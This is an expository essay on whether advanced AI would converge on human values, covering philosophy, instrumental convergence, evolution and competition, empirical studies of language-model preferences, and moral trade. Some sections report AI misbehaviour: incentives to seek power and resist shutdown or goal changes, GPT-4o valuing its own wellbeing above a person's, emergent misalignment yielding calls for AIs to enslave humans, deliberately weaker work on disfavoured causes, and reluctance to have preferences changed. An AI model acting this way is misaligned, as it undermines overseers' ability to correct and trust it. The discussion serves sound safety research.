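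Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that we can stop playing chess and consider whether to start again, but we cannot do the same with agency, because considering anything is an exercise of agency. Even someone deciding whether to commit suicide is looking for reasons. A shmagent that demands a reason to become an agent is therefore already exercising the agency it claims not to care about.

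Leffler (2019), in *New Shmagency Worries*, accepts that agents would defeat themselves by trying to become shmagents, but argues that the standard reply overlooks the possibility of beings who are already shmagents and are considering whether to become agents. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* defends the Kantian strategy differently, arguing that agency could give every agent reasons to act even if nobody had a reason to be an agent.

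Even if the defenders win this debate, a machine does not have to take part in it. Ferrero allows that some things could be wholly indifferent to agency, and argues only that they cannot coherently challenge it. A planner that predicts outcomes, scores them and acts could cover a continent with factories without ever asking for a reason. Ferrero also leaves open whether the nature of agency yields any specific moral rules. It might require only that an agent take the means to its ends, which a paperclip maximiser already does.

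### Would it be enough to understand suffering?

The philosopher David Pearce puts more weight on experience than on argument. He thinks a mind that fully understood suffering would care about it. Each of us feels as if our own pain were uniquely important, but he regards this as an illusion that helped our ancestors survive. According to Pearce, a true superintelligence would have access to every creature's point of view and weigh them all impartially. He expects that intelligent beings who can feel pleasure and pain will tend to abolish suffering wherever they can.

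There is some truth in this. People who watch a film shot inside a slaughterhouse sometimes stop eating meat, although they already knew that animals died there. But a torturer also needs to understand what hurts. Pearce can reply that the torturer's understanding is incomplete because he does not feel his victim's pain as his own. If full understanding requires feeling another's pain, a planner can manage without full understanding. It could predict where people will flinch, what they will say and how they will vote without feeling anything.

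Even a machine that felt the pain of everyone it thought about could stop thinking about them in so much detail instead of relieving their pain. Or, like Street's patients, it might still feel the sensation but no longer be troubled by it. Pearce struggles to imagine a superintelligent paperclip maximiser, but he grants that if one is feasible, the orthogonality thesis is most likely true of it.

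### When the world turns out to be different

In *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, Gillis (2016) challenges the idea that a machine built to make paperclips could keep that goal as its knowledge grew. An agent built to maximise phlogiston would face an ontological crisis if it discovered that phlogiston did not exist, because its goal would no longer fit its picture of the world. A man who has lived to please God faces the same kind of crisis if he stops believing in God. He might devote himself to his neighbours instead, or to the music he used to sing in church, but his old goal does not determine which he should choose.

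Gillis thinks that people survive these crises because their values are loose. A person wants somewhat different things in the morning and the evening, and can imagine how a friend would see a problem. After a shocking discovery, the person can respond from each of these perspectives. Some work better than others, and the person's values shift as the perspectives recombine. A machine with one rigid goal could not do this. It would be unable to do radical science or understand human minds, so people could recognize the danger early and destroy it. Gillis concludes that any machine clever enough to be a serious threat must be open to changing its values.

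This is a good objection to the assumption that goals stay fixed by default, but it is less convincing as a proof that they must change. People wanted water before they knew it was made of hydrogen and oxygen, and the discovery did not make them want something else. A machine that learns a new theory of matter could also look for whatever in that theory most resembles a paperclip. It would choose by its present standards, much as a planner uses its present scoring rule to decide whether to adopt another.

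Even if Gillis is right, values that change need not become moral. He thinks many minds might be drawn towards certain aims, such as keeping as many options open as possible. Human beings could be a serious obstacle to a machine with that aim. He admits that paperclip machines might drift to some alien goal before they became dangerous.

### If the moral truth is unwelcome

A machine that discovered the moral truth and obeyed it might not share our moral views, though people who look forward to such a machine usually expect it to agree with them. If the truth were that we should produce as much happiness as possible, the machine might replace us with beings who are happier and need less food. If animals counted as much as people, it might close every farm that raises them. Dung mentions the extreme case in which it would be morally good for humanity to become extinct. A moral superintelligence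 might then bring that about, and he thinks we probably ought not to resist.

Milder cases could also be uncomfortable. In *Living with artificial intelligence*, Price and Vold suggest that, for safety, we want machines that are ethically as well as cognitively superhuman. They then ask whether such machines would eventually have to police human values, since many of us sometimes fall well short of high moral standards.

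The realist reply to Street makes it harder to believe that moral truth resembles what we already value, because we have less reason to expect a moral truth to suit us if it has little basis in our evolved feelings. Singer and de Lazari-Radek argue that evolution would not have produced the principle that everyone's good counts equally, and they trust the principle partly for that reason. But few people live by it. Most parents would save their own child before two strangers, and many people would think less of a parent who did not.

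Moral truth would probably overlap with human values to some extent. Nearly everyone already thinks that pointless agony is bad, and it would be surprising if it turned out to be good. A realist can also say that our present dislike of a moral conclusion is weak evidence against it. Aristotle would probably have thought that a machine had gone badly wrong if it abolished slavery, even if argument could later have changed his mind. If a machine told us to do something that horrified us, we might be in his position or the machine might be mistaken, and our horror would feel the same in both cases.

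## Would evolution or competition give any intelligent mind familiar values?

Charles Darwin, in *The Descent of Man, and Selection in Relation to Sex* (1871), imagined humans raised in exactly the same conditions as hive-bees. Unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. Darwin still expected such creatures to have a conscience, or at least some feeling of right and wrong.

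The killings make sense in a hive, where one queen lays nearly all the eggs and daughters who do not normally breed do the work. The queen's sons do no work, so the workers drive them out to die when food runs short. A fertile daughter is a potential rival to the queen. An intelligent bee might therefore feel as guilty about sparing her brother as a woman would about killing hers. Social life would give both species a conscience, but what they felt was right would depend on how each species breeds and lives.

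Minds might also come to share values because they have to survive among others, even if reason does not lead them to moral truth. That pressure may make a mind trustworthy, fair and curious, whatever its makers intended. Whether we would recognise its values depends on how many of them come from problems that all social creatures face, and how many from details of its own kind's social life, such as having queens and drones.

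### The same means for different ends

Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro pointed out that some things are useful for almost any goal. The machine that counts grains of sand on Boracay and the machine that calculates digits of pi would both do better with more electricity, more computers and better information. Each would also have reason to stay switched on and to stop anyone from changing its goals. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with different final values will seek many of the same means.

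These machines would share no final values. Like Ann and Ben, they have a reason to compete because they want the same thing, in this case computers, and a computer that is counting sand is unavailable for calculating pi. Information is easier to share, since one machine can copy the other's map without taking it away. But a machine that expects a fight over computers may want to keep its map secret.

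In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (June 2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney gives a general proof that power is useful in this way. He counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, including gambles between outcomes. He considers an agent whose final values are random, so that no outcome is more likely than another to be its favourite.

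Suppose this agent must go through one of two doors. Behind the left door it can do everything it could behind the right, and something else. Tarsney proves that it is more likely to go left, since the extra option may be exactly what it wants, and if not, it has lost nothing. If the left door improves its options in every direction, as a large sum of money might, the agent is practically certain to go left. Survival is similar, at least in an idealised case, because a living agent can always do nothing and get the same result as if it had died.

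But most real choices open some options and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what an agent with random values will choose. For example, suppose an agent will get one of four jobs by lot. It can either remove one job and draw from the other three, or keep all four and enter three tickets for one job and one for each of the others. An easygoing agent that hates one job and likes the rest equally should remove the one it hates. It is then certain to get a job it likes, while the extra tickets would give it a five-in-six chance. A fussy agent that likes only one job should take the extra tickets, which give it a one-in-two chance of that job instead of one in three. We cannot say which option a random agent is more likely to take without knowing something about how agents get their values.

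The proof is more informative about an agent that could gain nearly absolute power. Such power would let the agent bring about almost any outcome, so it would be tempted to seek that power whatever its goals, unless the attempt would badly set back those goals or its prospects were already good. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may have little predictive value in a world more like ours, where even the strongest agents cannot hope to control everything and seeking power is risky.

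One agent can have power without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any topping another suggests. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. If they want different toppings and refuse to defer, one friend can be sure of getting mushrooms only if the others cannot prevent it. Tarsney leaves open exactly when an agent that seeks power would also try to take it from others, and he does not claim that real machines will have random values.

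### Wanting power and taking it

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that although power is useful for many goals, it does not follow that intelligent machines would seize enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Money, for example, would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent may find something useful but not pursue it, or pursue it only within limits.

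He also criticises a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, based, in effect, on counting a machine's options. Shutdown leaves a machine in one state forever, while staying on lets it reach many. In a simple version, a machine can end up in any of four states, one of which is shutdown, and each is equally likely to be its favourite. The chance that it prefers to stay on is then three in four.

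Thorstad replies by replacing the single shutdown state with many states in a place called Dreamland. The machine can never leave Dreamland and can do only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states and the other three remain, a machine with random values will choose to go there 97 times out of 100. If the counting argument is right, we can therefore make machines safe by telling them about Dreamland. Objecting that a sophisticated machine would regard all those states as much the same means giving up the idea that we can predict what a machine will want by counting its options.

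He makes the same point about people. He could commit many crimes against an old lady who needs help crossing the street, but adding more crimes to the list would not make him more likely to commit one. That likelihood depends on how he came to have his values.

This is a good objection to predicting a machine's behaviour by counting possible goals. But Thorstad stays out of the bank because he cares about other people, and instrumental convergence gives us no reason to expect a machine to do the same. He expects capable machines to learn this concern well enough. To illustrate, he asked the language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a refusal in conversation is only weak evidence of what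 a machine would do if it could act. GPT-4o had also learned from a huge amount of human writing, so its answer does not show what a mind without that training would value.

### How values help a mind to think

Francis Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, from August 2026, describes how living things came to have values. Unlike a river in a drought, a thirsty animal looks for water. Heylighen says they differ because an organism must constantly rebuild itself from food and energy or die. Even a bacterium changes direction when it senses that food is getting scarcer. An animal that spits out a bitter berry is using taste as a substitute for natural selection, which would otherwise kill the animals that ate poison.

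Heylighen argues that values also make intelligence possible, because a creature uses them to decide what to notice. A chess player with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns would have about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> sequences to consider, more than there are particles in the universe. Life outside chess does not even have a fixed list of moves. A mind therefore could not form a complete and neutral picture of the world first and consult its values afterwards. He concludes that knowledge and values evolved together and that a realistic intelligence cannot separate them.

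He is probably right that a mind needs some values to decide what is relevant, but this does not tell us which values it needs. A bat notices insects that a cow ignores, and a machine that made paperclips would learn to notice wire. Darwin's bees could have values inseparable from their intelligence and still think it right to kill their brothers.

Heylighen also uses the argument against instrumental convergence. A paperclip machine trying to remove every obstacle would have to consider termites, rust and sunspots. If it replaced wood with metal to stop the termites, rust would become a bigger problem. It could never list every obstacle. This shows that no machine could plan perfectly, but people have dammed rivers and conquered countries without such a list. A machine could also gain a great deal of power by using rules of thumb.

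### Machines that do not have to feed themselves

The evolutionary argument does not easily apply to machines, as Heylighen himself says. If a data centre loses power, a language model stops, and staff have to restore the supply. Its predecessors did not survive by finding their own electricity. Heylighen says such systems have "acquired preferences", learned from human writing and users' reactions, rather than inherent values like an animal's.

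He finds this reassuring. Animals had to compete for food and mates, and he thinks this gave them a drive to dominate. Developers select AI systems for being useful, so he expects flattery to be a bigger problem than conquest. He also argues that language models choose their next steps by what seems plausible given human writing, which makes monstrous plans very unlikely.

If he is right, these machines inherited neither an animal's greed nor its affection for its young. They may have familiar values because they learned from us, much as Kurzweil expects machines modelled on the human brain to be human in character. That would not be a reason to expect the same values in an intelligent alien that had not learned from humans.

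A machine with no inherited fear of death could still protect itself in order to finish a task. Heylighen answers that the values it learned from human writing would keep it from choosing harmful means, but only tests of real systems can show how reliably they do.

Natural selection might also start to affect machines. Suppose companies copy the systems that earn the most money and delete the rest, or each system has to pay for its own computers. The machines would then need money much as animals need food, and over many generations their values might change to suit that need.

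### What competition might favour

Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* describes a future in which competition eliminates everything we value, because any agent that spends resources on art or kindness falls behind one that spends them all on growth. In a July 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?*, Carlsmith looked for ways good values might be inherently disadvantaged in such competition. His example of a dangerous rival is "locust-like" values, which favour only growing and consuming resources as fast as possible.

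Even a slightly slower growth rate matters if it lasts. Suppose two populations of machines start at the same size. One reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year, while the other spends a tenth of its surplus on things it enjoys and grows by 9%. The faster population would be about 71% of the total after 100 years and 99% after 500. Patient machines could avoid falling behind by reinvesting everything now and enjoying themselves much later. But a patient machine that loved paperclips could do the same, so this kind of competition would not favour kindness over a love of paperclips.

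Robin Hanson replies to Alexander in *Earth: A Status Report* that competition has governed life for four billion years without destroying all value. He thinks most creatures with brains, including about a hundred billion humans, have had lives worth living. This is a fair reply to the claim that competition always destroys what is good. It is less helpful for predicting what machines would be like, because all of those creatures had bodies to feed and most had to find mates.

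Millidge (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, argues that competition created many of our values. A group that works together can beat individuals who fight one another, so selection favours whatever holds a group together. Affection gives an animal friends who will help when it is in trouble. Anger leads it to punish cheats, and even envy may stop one member from becoming too powerful. Curiosity leads it to explore and learn. Many other mammals have similar drives. Human cultures then developed more abstract values, such as duty and justice, which encourage cooperation on a larger scale. Millidge suggests that a society of many AIs might develop similar values for the same reasons.

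He does not expect this under all conditions. It depends, among other things, on the AIs having roughly equal power, remembering who has cheated, and not being too clever. On his account, a rule such as "do not steal" saves us from working out each time whether a theft would benefit us. An AI that could do the calculation every time would not need the rule. It might cooperate for as long as it existed, but only because cheating never became worthwhile. If AIs could read one another's thoughts, they might not need trust either. Millidge (2026) describes the whole subject as highly speculative in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, a companion essay comparing one ruling AI with many competing ones.

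### Trust and affection that leave humans out

Readers on the forum LessWrong, where the talk also appeared as *When does competition lead to recognisable values?*, raised several objections. One reader thought that evolution could have solved the same problems with very different drives. A crab's leg and a mouse's leg are both good for walking, but someone who had seen only mice would not predict the crab's. Other intelligent, tool-using animals might have social instincts that differ from ours just as much.

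Another reader doubted that competition would favour affection and play for long, even if they are useful. The reader compared Millidge's argument to the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's suggestion that a machine would do science and make art if it wanted to find simpler descriptions of what it sensed. Yudkowsky had objected that the machine could do much better by having something encrypt long strings of zeros and then reveal the key, so that apparently random data suddenly became very simple. Science and art help the machine achieve its goal but are not the best way to do so. Similarly, friends may help an AI compete, but it might do better to fill every available chip with copies of itself.

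The same reader distinguished caring about a friend for the friend's sake from being friendly because it is useful. People easily drop useful habits when their circumstances change. The reader had used one type of appointment calendar for five years but switched when someone recommended a better one. An AI that was friendly only out of habit could drop a friend just as easily. Humans evolved a more durable affection, which can last after a friend has stopped being useful. Millidge's account of values as shortcuts does not explain why a machine would have such affection.

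Even lasting affection among machines might not extend to us. Another reader pointed out that corporations have reputations and keep agreements, which is useful, but that a world containing only corporations would be dead. Machines could likewise trust and help one another without feeling anything. They could also exclude humans, just as a poultry farmer and his bank may trust each other completely without benefiting the chickens. Another reader noted that human kindness developed mostly among beings of similar power, and that our treatment of other species is not encouraging.

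In a reply that appears to be Millidge's own, the writer mostly agreed. He still thought many kinds of minds might cooperate, but he accepted that their cooperation need not involve humans or lead to values we would consider good.

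## What do present AI systems show?

Language models are the most capable artificial minds that anyone can test, but they are poor evidence about the convergence claim. A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing. Its developers then train it towards the answers they want, often by rewarding those that human raters prefer. If the finished model agrees with people about what is good, it may only be repeating what it learned from them, so the agreement does not show that intelligence leads to human values.

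Tests of these models can still show whether a machine ranks outcomes consistently, whether it acts on that ranking, and how easily training changes the ranking. Finding that models disagree with people would also be more informative than finding that they agree. If models trained on human writing still favored outcomes that few people want, we could expect even less agreement from a mind that had never read human writing.

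### From choices to utilities

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to measure models' values. It tested 23 language models using 500 short descriptions of events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The researchers showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B".

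There are 124,750 ways to pair 500 outcomes, so the researchers tested roughly 9,000 pairs, mostly ones whose order was still unclear. They asked the model about each pair 20 times and swapped the two options half the time, because some models tend to pick whichever option comes first.

A model may choose the kayak in 16 answers out of 20 and something else in the other four. To allow for this, Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which measures how much its utility fluctuates from one answer to the next. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then

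P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ<sub>*x*</sub> − μ<sub>*y*</sub>) / √(σ<sub>*x*</sub>² + σ<sub>*y*</sub>²))

where Φ converts the gap between the averages into a probability, using the normal bell curve. If the averages are equal, the probability is 50%. If they differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, it is about 84%. A computer searches for the values of μ and σ² that best match the model's answers.

This procedure would produce utilities even for a model that answered by tossing a coin, so the researchers checked whether the utilities predicted answers left out of the calculation. The utilities predicted 92% of these answers for GPT-4o, compared with 50.3% for coin tosses. The researchers also looked for circular preferences, like those of the man with the tea, coffee and cocoa. Coin tosses would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less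 than 1% of sets.

More capable models were more consistent. The accuracy of the fitted utilities correlated at 0.76 with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.) More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility, as Ann did when she compared drawing lots with fighting.

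In another test, models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This suggests that the rankings are not just a product of choosing between two lettered options, although the test did not measure whether models would act on their answers.

### Why models resemble one another

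Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models had more similar utilities. They measured this with cosine similarity, which treats each model's list of utilities as an arrow. It is 1 if two arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. They also grouped each model with the four closest to it in exam score. The spread of utilities within these groups fell sharply as the scores rose, with a correlation of −0.98.

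This result may not support the convergence claim, because the measure cannot always distinguish shared values from self-regarding ones. If we subtract each person's average from their utilities for the three outcomes in the water, the cosine similarity between Ann and Ben is −0.14. If we instead describe the same outcomes to each of them as "You take the seat", "The other swimmer takes the seat" and "You both drown", both would answer 10, 2 and 0. Their similarity would then be 1, but they would still fight over the seat. Many of the 500 outcomes are also about "you", including "You receive $500,000". Two models that both rate this highly are rating different outcomes, because "you" refers to a different model each time.

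Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the similarity comes from overlapping training data. Developers usually train larger models on more text, so two large models may have most of their training text in common, and their developers may then reward similar answers. A better test would be to train equally capable models on texts that express very different values. If the models still agreed, shared text would be a less likely explanation.

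Newer models are even more alike. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave ten leading models 3,000 everyday dilemmas and recorded which values their choices favoured. Every pair of models correlated at between 0.99 and 1.00, while 47 human participants differed considerably from one another. The models' average also correlated at 0.99 with the human average.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that most of the leading models came closest to a profile of values held by only 10.5% of respondents to the World Values Survey. The paper describes this profile as a socially approved extreme rather than the centre of human values.

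These findings are compatible, because a correlation reflects the pattern of high and low scores but not how extreme they are. If people give three values scores of 5, 4 and 3 and a model gives them 9, 5 and 1, the correlation is exactly 1. A model could also match a group's average without matching anyone in it, for example if half the group puts tradition first and half puts freedom first.

### An exchange rate between lives

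The most widely discussed result in *Utility Engineering* concerns the value of human lives. Mazeika and colleagues measured the utility of saving different numbers of people from different countries, and fitted a curve for each country:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

Here *N* is the number of people and ln is the natural logarithm, so each additional life adds less utility than the one before. Suppose a model's curve is ln *N* for Americans and ln *N* + 2.3 for Japanese people. Ten American lives have a utility of ln 10, or about 2.3, and so does one Japanese life. The exchange rate is then ten American lives to one Japanese life, roughly what the researchers found for GPT-4o.

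The rate for Nigerians was even more lopsided. Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, a later post that uses a similar method, cites the original result as about 20 American lives to one Nigerian life. GPT-4o also appeared to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people. The model may deny valuing one nation's people more than another's if asked directly.

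Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two states of the world it would prefer. They never asked it to decide who should die, so the ten-to-one rate does not show that it would let nine Americans die to save one Japanese person. A model could interpret their question as asking which piece of news is better, and its choice may then depend on what the news implies about the rest of the world. The researchers acknowledge a related problem, that each model may assume a different starting point. For example, a model that assumed cancer had already been cured would place little value on news of a cure.

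A reader reran part of the experiment with new wording, which stated explicitly that if the people in one option were saved, those in the other would die. With the original wording, GPT-4o treated about 6.2 American lives as equal to one Japanese life. With the new wording, the figure fell to 1.7. The rate between American and Nigerian lives fell from about 12 to 2. One of the original researchers replied that the two wordings describe different states of the world, so the utilities should differ somewhat. He agreed that a model has no single utility function, and said that the rates came much closer to one-to-one when models reasoned before answering.

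The reader also tested a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, on its apparent selfishness. It valued healthy years of life for "you" much less when the wording included a reminder that "you" meant an AI assistant. In human writing, "you" is nearly always a person, so the model may have answered as a person would.

### No preference

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that forcing a choice had produced the ranking of nationalities. They asked GPT-4o, for every pair of 11 countries, whether it would rather save a person from one or a person from the other. The model favoured some countries when it had to answer on a four-point scale with no neutral option. When they added a fifth option, "No preference", it chose that for every pair.

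Mazeika and colleagues have a partial answer, because their method already detects some indifference. When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked whichever was labelled A. When they raised the sum to $10,000 or lowered it to $1,000, it chose the same option in either order. They conclude that a model always picks the same letter to express indifference when it has no other way to do so. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into an even split, so they can't explain a steady preference for one country.

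A model might also choose "No preference" because its developers trained it to say that all lives are equal. People do something similar when they sincerely say they treat everyone alike but favour their relatives whenever they have to choose. Or the forced choice may have made a tiny leaning that affects nothing else look like a firm ranking. We cannot tell from the two experiments which of these explanations is right.

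Wording also affects models' answers to questions that don't compare lives. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 survey questions and changed only the order of the answers, or whether the model had to reply with a number or with words. The models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between people in different countries. Cook, Modig and colleagues found in *What Do LLMs Want?* that a model can choose differently when a decision about sharing resources is presented as a currency exchange.

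However, Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o's ranking of outcomes stayed much the same across seven languages, and when they added typing errors, relabelled the options or put long stretches of unrelated computer code before the question. But a ranking can stay the same while the gaps between outcomes change, as happened in the reader's experiment. The kind of context may also matter. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models doing different jobs, such as writing a news article or a video script. The models' preferences shifted substantially from one job to another. A model's answers may therefore be unaffected by code it has just read but change when it is writing as a journalist.

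### Do models work harder for what they prefer?

A ranking would matter most if it affected what a model does when nobody is asking about its values. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven more recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They first repeated the method of *Utility Engineering* with outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. The models were again very consistent, and the fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices that had not been used to fit them.

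The models then entered a make-believe writing competition. Each wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. According to the instructions, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if the model's entry won. One version of the instructions named an outcome the model had ranked high, and the other named one it had ranked low. Three other language models judged the two entries without knowing what was at stake.

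If the models cared about these outcomes as people care about theirs, we would expect them to do better work for the outcomes they preferred. Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect.

The models could write better entries than they ordinarily did, and the judges could tell the difference. When Zhou and Ackerman added a plea to try hard, the resulting entries beat the ordinary ones 77% of the time. Telling a model that it was "world-class" rather than "skilled" gave it a win rate of 61%. When the sponsor's cause was plainly harmful, the entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor, even after the researchers removed outright refusals.

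The models may not have believed in the sponsor, although this fits poorly with the effect of harmful causes. It seems more likely that ranking outcomes and working towards them are largely separate abilities in these models. A planner like the one in the metalworks uses its ranking to choose every action, whereas these models may produce a ranking only when someone asks for it. They could still cause harm if a company built a system that asked a model to rank plans and then carried out the top one, because the ranking would then determine what the system did.

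People are inconsistent in a similar way. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, the correlation between the values in questionnaire answers and the values favoured by choices in the dilemmas was 0.41 for the human participants and only 0.32 for the models.

### How training changes a model's values

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's preferences. For each question, they had a language model play six American citizens, with ages, jobs and incomes taken from census records, and vote as each of them between two outcomes. They then trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to make the same choices as this simulated assembly. To protect its other abilities, they penalised changes in how it processed ordinary text. The model agreed with the assembly's majority on 73.2% of questions before training and, afterwards, on 90.6% of questions it had not been trained on.

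Training can also change a model in ways its trainers did not intend. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without warning the user. The training examples contained nothing about ethics or politics, but the model sometimes gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects or wrote that AIs should enslave humans. The effect did not appear when the user in the examples asked for flawed code for a security class. The code was equally insecure in both cases, so the effect seems to have come from the deception.

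Both results fit the orthogonality thesis, since a modest amount of training changed what the models favoured without first making them more or less intelligent. They are also evidence against the idea that each value can be replaced separately. In GPT-4o, writing bad code for an unsuspecting user was apparently connected with hostility towards people in general. The model may have learned this connection from human writing, because someone who secretly sabotages a customer's software is more likely than most people to be malicious in other ways. A mind that had not learned from humans might not make the same connection.

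### Do more capable models have better values?

If intelligence led to good values, more capable models should on average have better ones. Mazeika and colleagues compared several tendencies with models' exam scores:

| Tendency in the model's choices | Correlation with exam score |
|---|---|
| Preferring outcomes that give it power by force | −0.64 |
| Preferring outcomes that give it power without force | 0.12 |
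| Preferring the spread of AIs similar to itself | 0.20 |
| Accepting changes to its own preferences | −0.64 |

The first row is encouraging because more capable models were less attracted to coercive power, although a few high-scoring models still favoured it. This could be because better reasoning shows that coercion is wrong. But developers also train their models to reject violence, and more capable models may learn this better. Either explanation would produce a similar correlation.

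Newer models did poorer work for harmful causes, which suggests that a model's training against harm affects its work even when it does not refuse a task. But a model that does worse work is harder to supervise than one that refuses, and people may sometimes disagree with it about which causes are harmful.

The last row concerns changes to a model's own preferences. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and asked it to compare these futures with other events. The more capable models gave lower ratings to reversals of their strongest preferences. This resembles Gandhi's refusal of the pill that would make him want to kill, but the researchers stress that it does not show present models resisting such changes in practice. Such reluctance might protect a model's good values from someone who wanted to corrupt it, but would also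 make its developers' mistakes harder to correct.

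## Can agents cooperate without sharing values?

People trade every day with strangers whose values they know nothing about, and sometimes they have something to trade only because their values differ. This counts against the dependence claim, which says that agents can cooperate only when they share values. If the claim is right, it is very bad news, because nothing in reason, evolution or training seems to guarantee that every intelligent mind will want what we want.

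### Trading with someone who wants something else

Two agents, A and B, have 10 units of land and 10 units of energy between them. A wants to plant forests, so each unit of land adds 3 to its utility and each unit of energy adds 1. B wants to run enormous calculations, so it gets 1 from each unit of land and 3 from each unit of energy.

| Division | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Each has 5 land and 5 energy | 15 + 5 = 20 | 5 + 15 = 20 |
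| A has all the land and B has all the energy | 30 | 30 |

If they start with equal shares and swap, both go from 20 to 30. Neither has to admire or even understand the other's project.

Now suppose B has the same values as A. All the land and energy are worth 3 × 10 + 1 × 10 = 40 to either of them, so their utilities add up to 40 however they divide them, and any swap that helps one hurts the other. In real life, people with identical tastes do trade, for instance when one has all the bread and the other has all the cheese. But if they already have equal shares of both, they have no reason to swap.

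Robin Hanson makes a similar point about houses in *Seek Peace, Not Values*. If you love sea views and your neighbours become much richer than you, they may outbid you for the coast, so you would be better off if they preferred mountains.

The philosopher David Chalmers warned that humans could not expect to survive in the long run alongside a powerful AI that valued scientific progress but was neutral about human existence. Hanson replied that people already live in peace with very different foreigners through trade, contracts, law and treaties. These require the parties to predict one another's behaviour and translate one another's words, but not to share other values. He thinks worrying about robots' values distracts people from better protections, such as having humans and robots live among one another under the same institutions, though he doesn't claim that robots would be harmless.

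The example of land and energy supports Hanson, but it assumes that A and B both keep their side of the bargain and that neither minds what the other does with its share.

### Trading for moral reasons

People can also trade over what they think is right. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about animal suffering, and she gives about $100 a year to charities that fight poverty. Paul gives 10% of his income to such charities but eats meat, because he thinks animals don't matter morally. Paul agrees to become a vegetarian in return for Victoria giving 1% of her income to fight poverty. He loses a little convenience, and several hundred dollars a year go to the poor. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost. Both think the agreement has made the world better, although they still disagree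 about animals.

Even people with opposite views on an issue can make such a deal. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. Their donations would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead, a charity they both support.

The deal can work even if each donor thinks their own side spends money twice as well as the other. Each then believes the opposing $1,000 would cancel only half of their own donation, so the two donations together would be worth $500 to their cause. Each should accept the deal if a dollar for Oxfam is more than a quarter as good as a dollar for the campaign.

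Voters have made similar trades. In the 2000 American presidential election, some people in closely contested states preferred Ralph Nader, who could not win, but wanted Al Gore to beat George W. Bush. Websites matched them with Gore supporters in states where the result was not in doubt, and each voted for the other's candidate. Gore gained a vote where it might decide the election, and Nader still got a vote towards the 5% he needed to qualify for federal funding. A federal appeals court later held that the American constitution protects such swaps if they are honest and no money changes hands.

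Sometimes no single plan is better for two people than acting separately. Suppose each spends Sunday on a different charitable project and rates the day at 10. If they worked together on one of the projects, the person whose project it was would rate the day at 16 and the other would rate it at 8. Neither would agree to join the other's project outright, but tossing a coin to choose the project is worth 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 8 = 12 to each. Ord also suggests that the person whose project they choose could give some money to the other's favourite charity.

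A moral trade improves the world only by the traders' own standards. A cattle farmer might think that Victoria and Paul's agreement has made things worse. Ord expects such harms to be smaller than the benefits if people of all views take part, but he admits that nobody has a clear way to add up gains measured by different moral theories.

### Dividing the galaxies

In an essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that people are more likely to reach an excellent future by trading than by coming to agree. They imagine that most people want a pleasant, familiar kind of world, while a minority are total utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible wherever it occurs. The majority could have the Milky Way, and the minority every other galaxy within reach. Each group would get nearly everything it wants, because most people have little use for distant galaxies and the utilitarians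 would lose little by giving up one galaxy.

Groups could trade on other differences too. One might want planets that humans can live on while another needs only raw material. An impatient group could take more now and let a patient group have more later. Some groups might be more willing than others to gamble on a distant galaxy that aliens may already have settled.

Sometimes the same resources can serve two groups' values at once. Suppose that one group cares only about bliss and another cares mainly about wisdom. If they split the resources equally and use them separately, each gets 50% of what it could have had with all of them. If they build one society whose members are both blissful and wise, each might get 90%.

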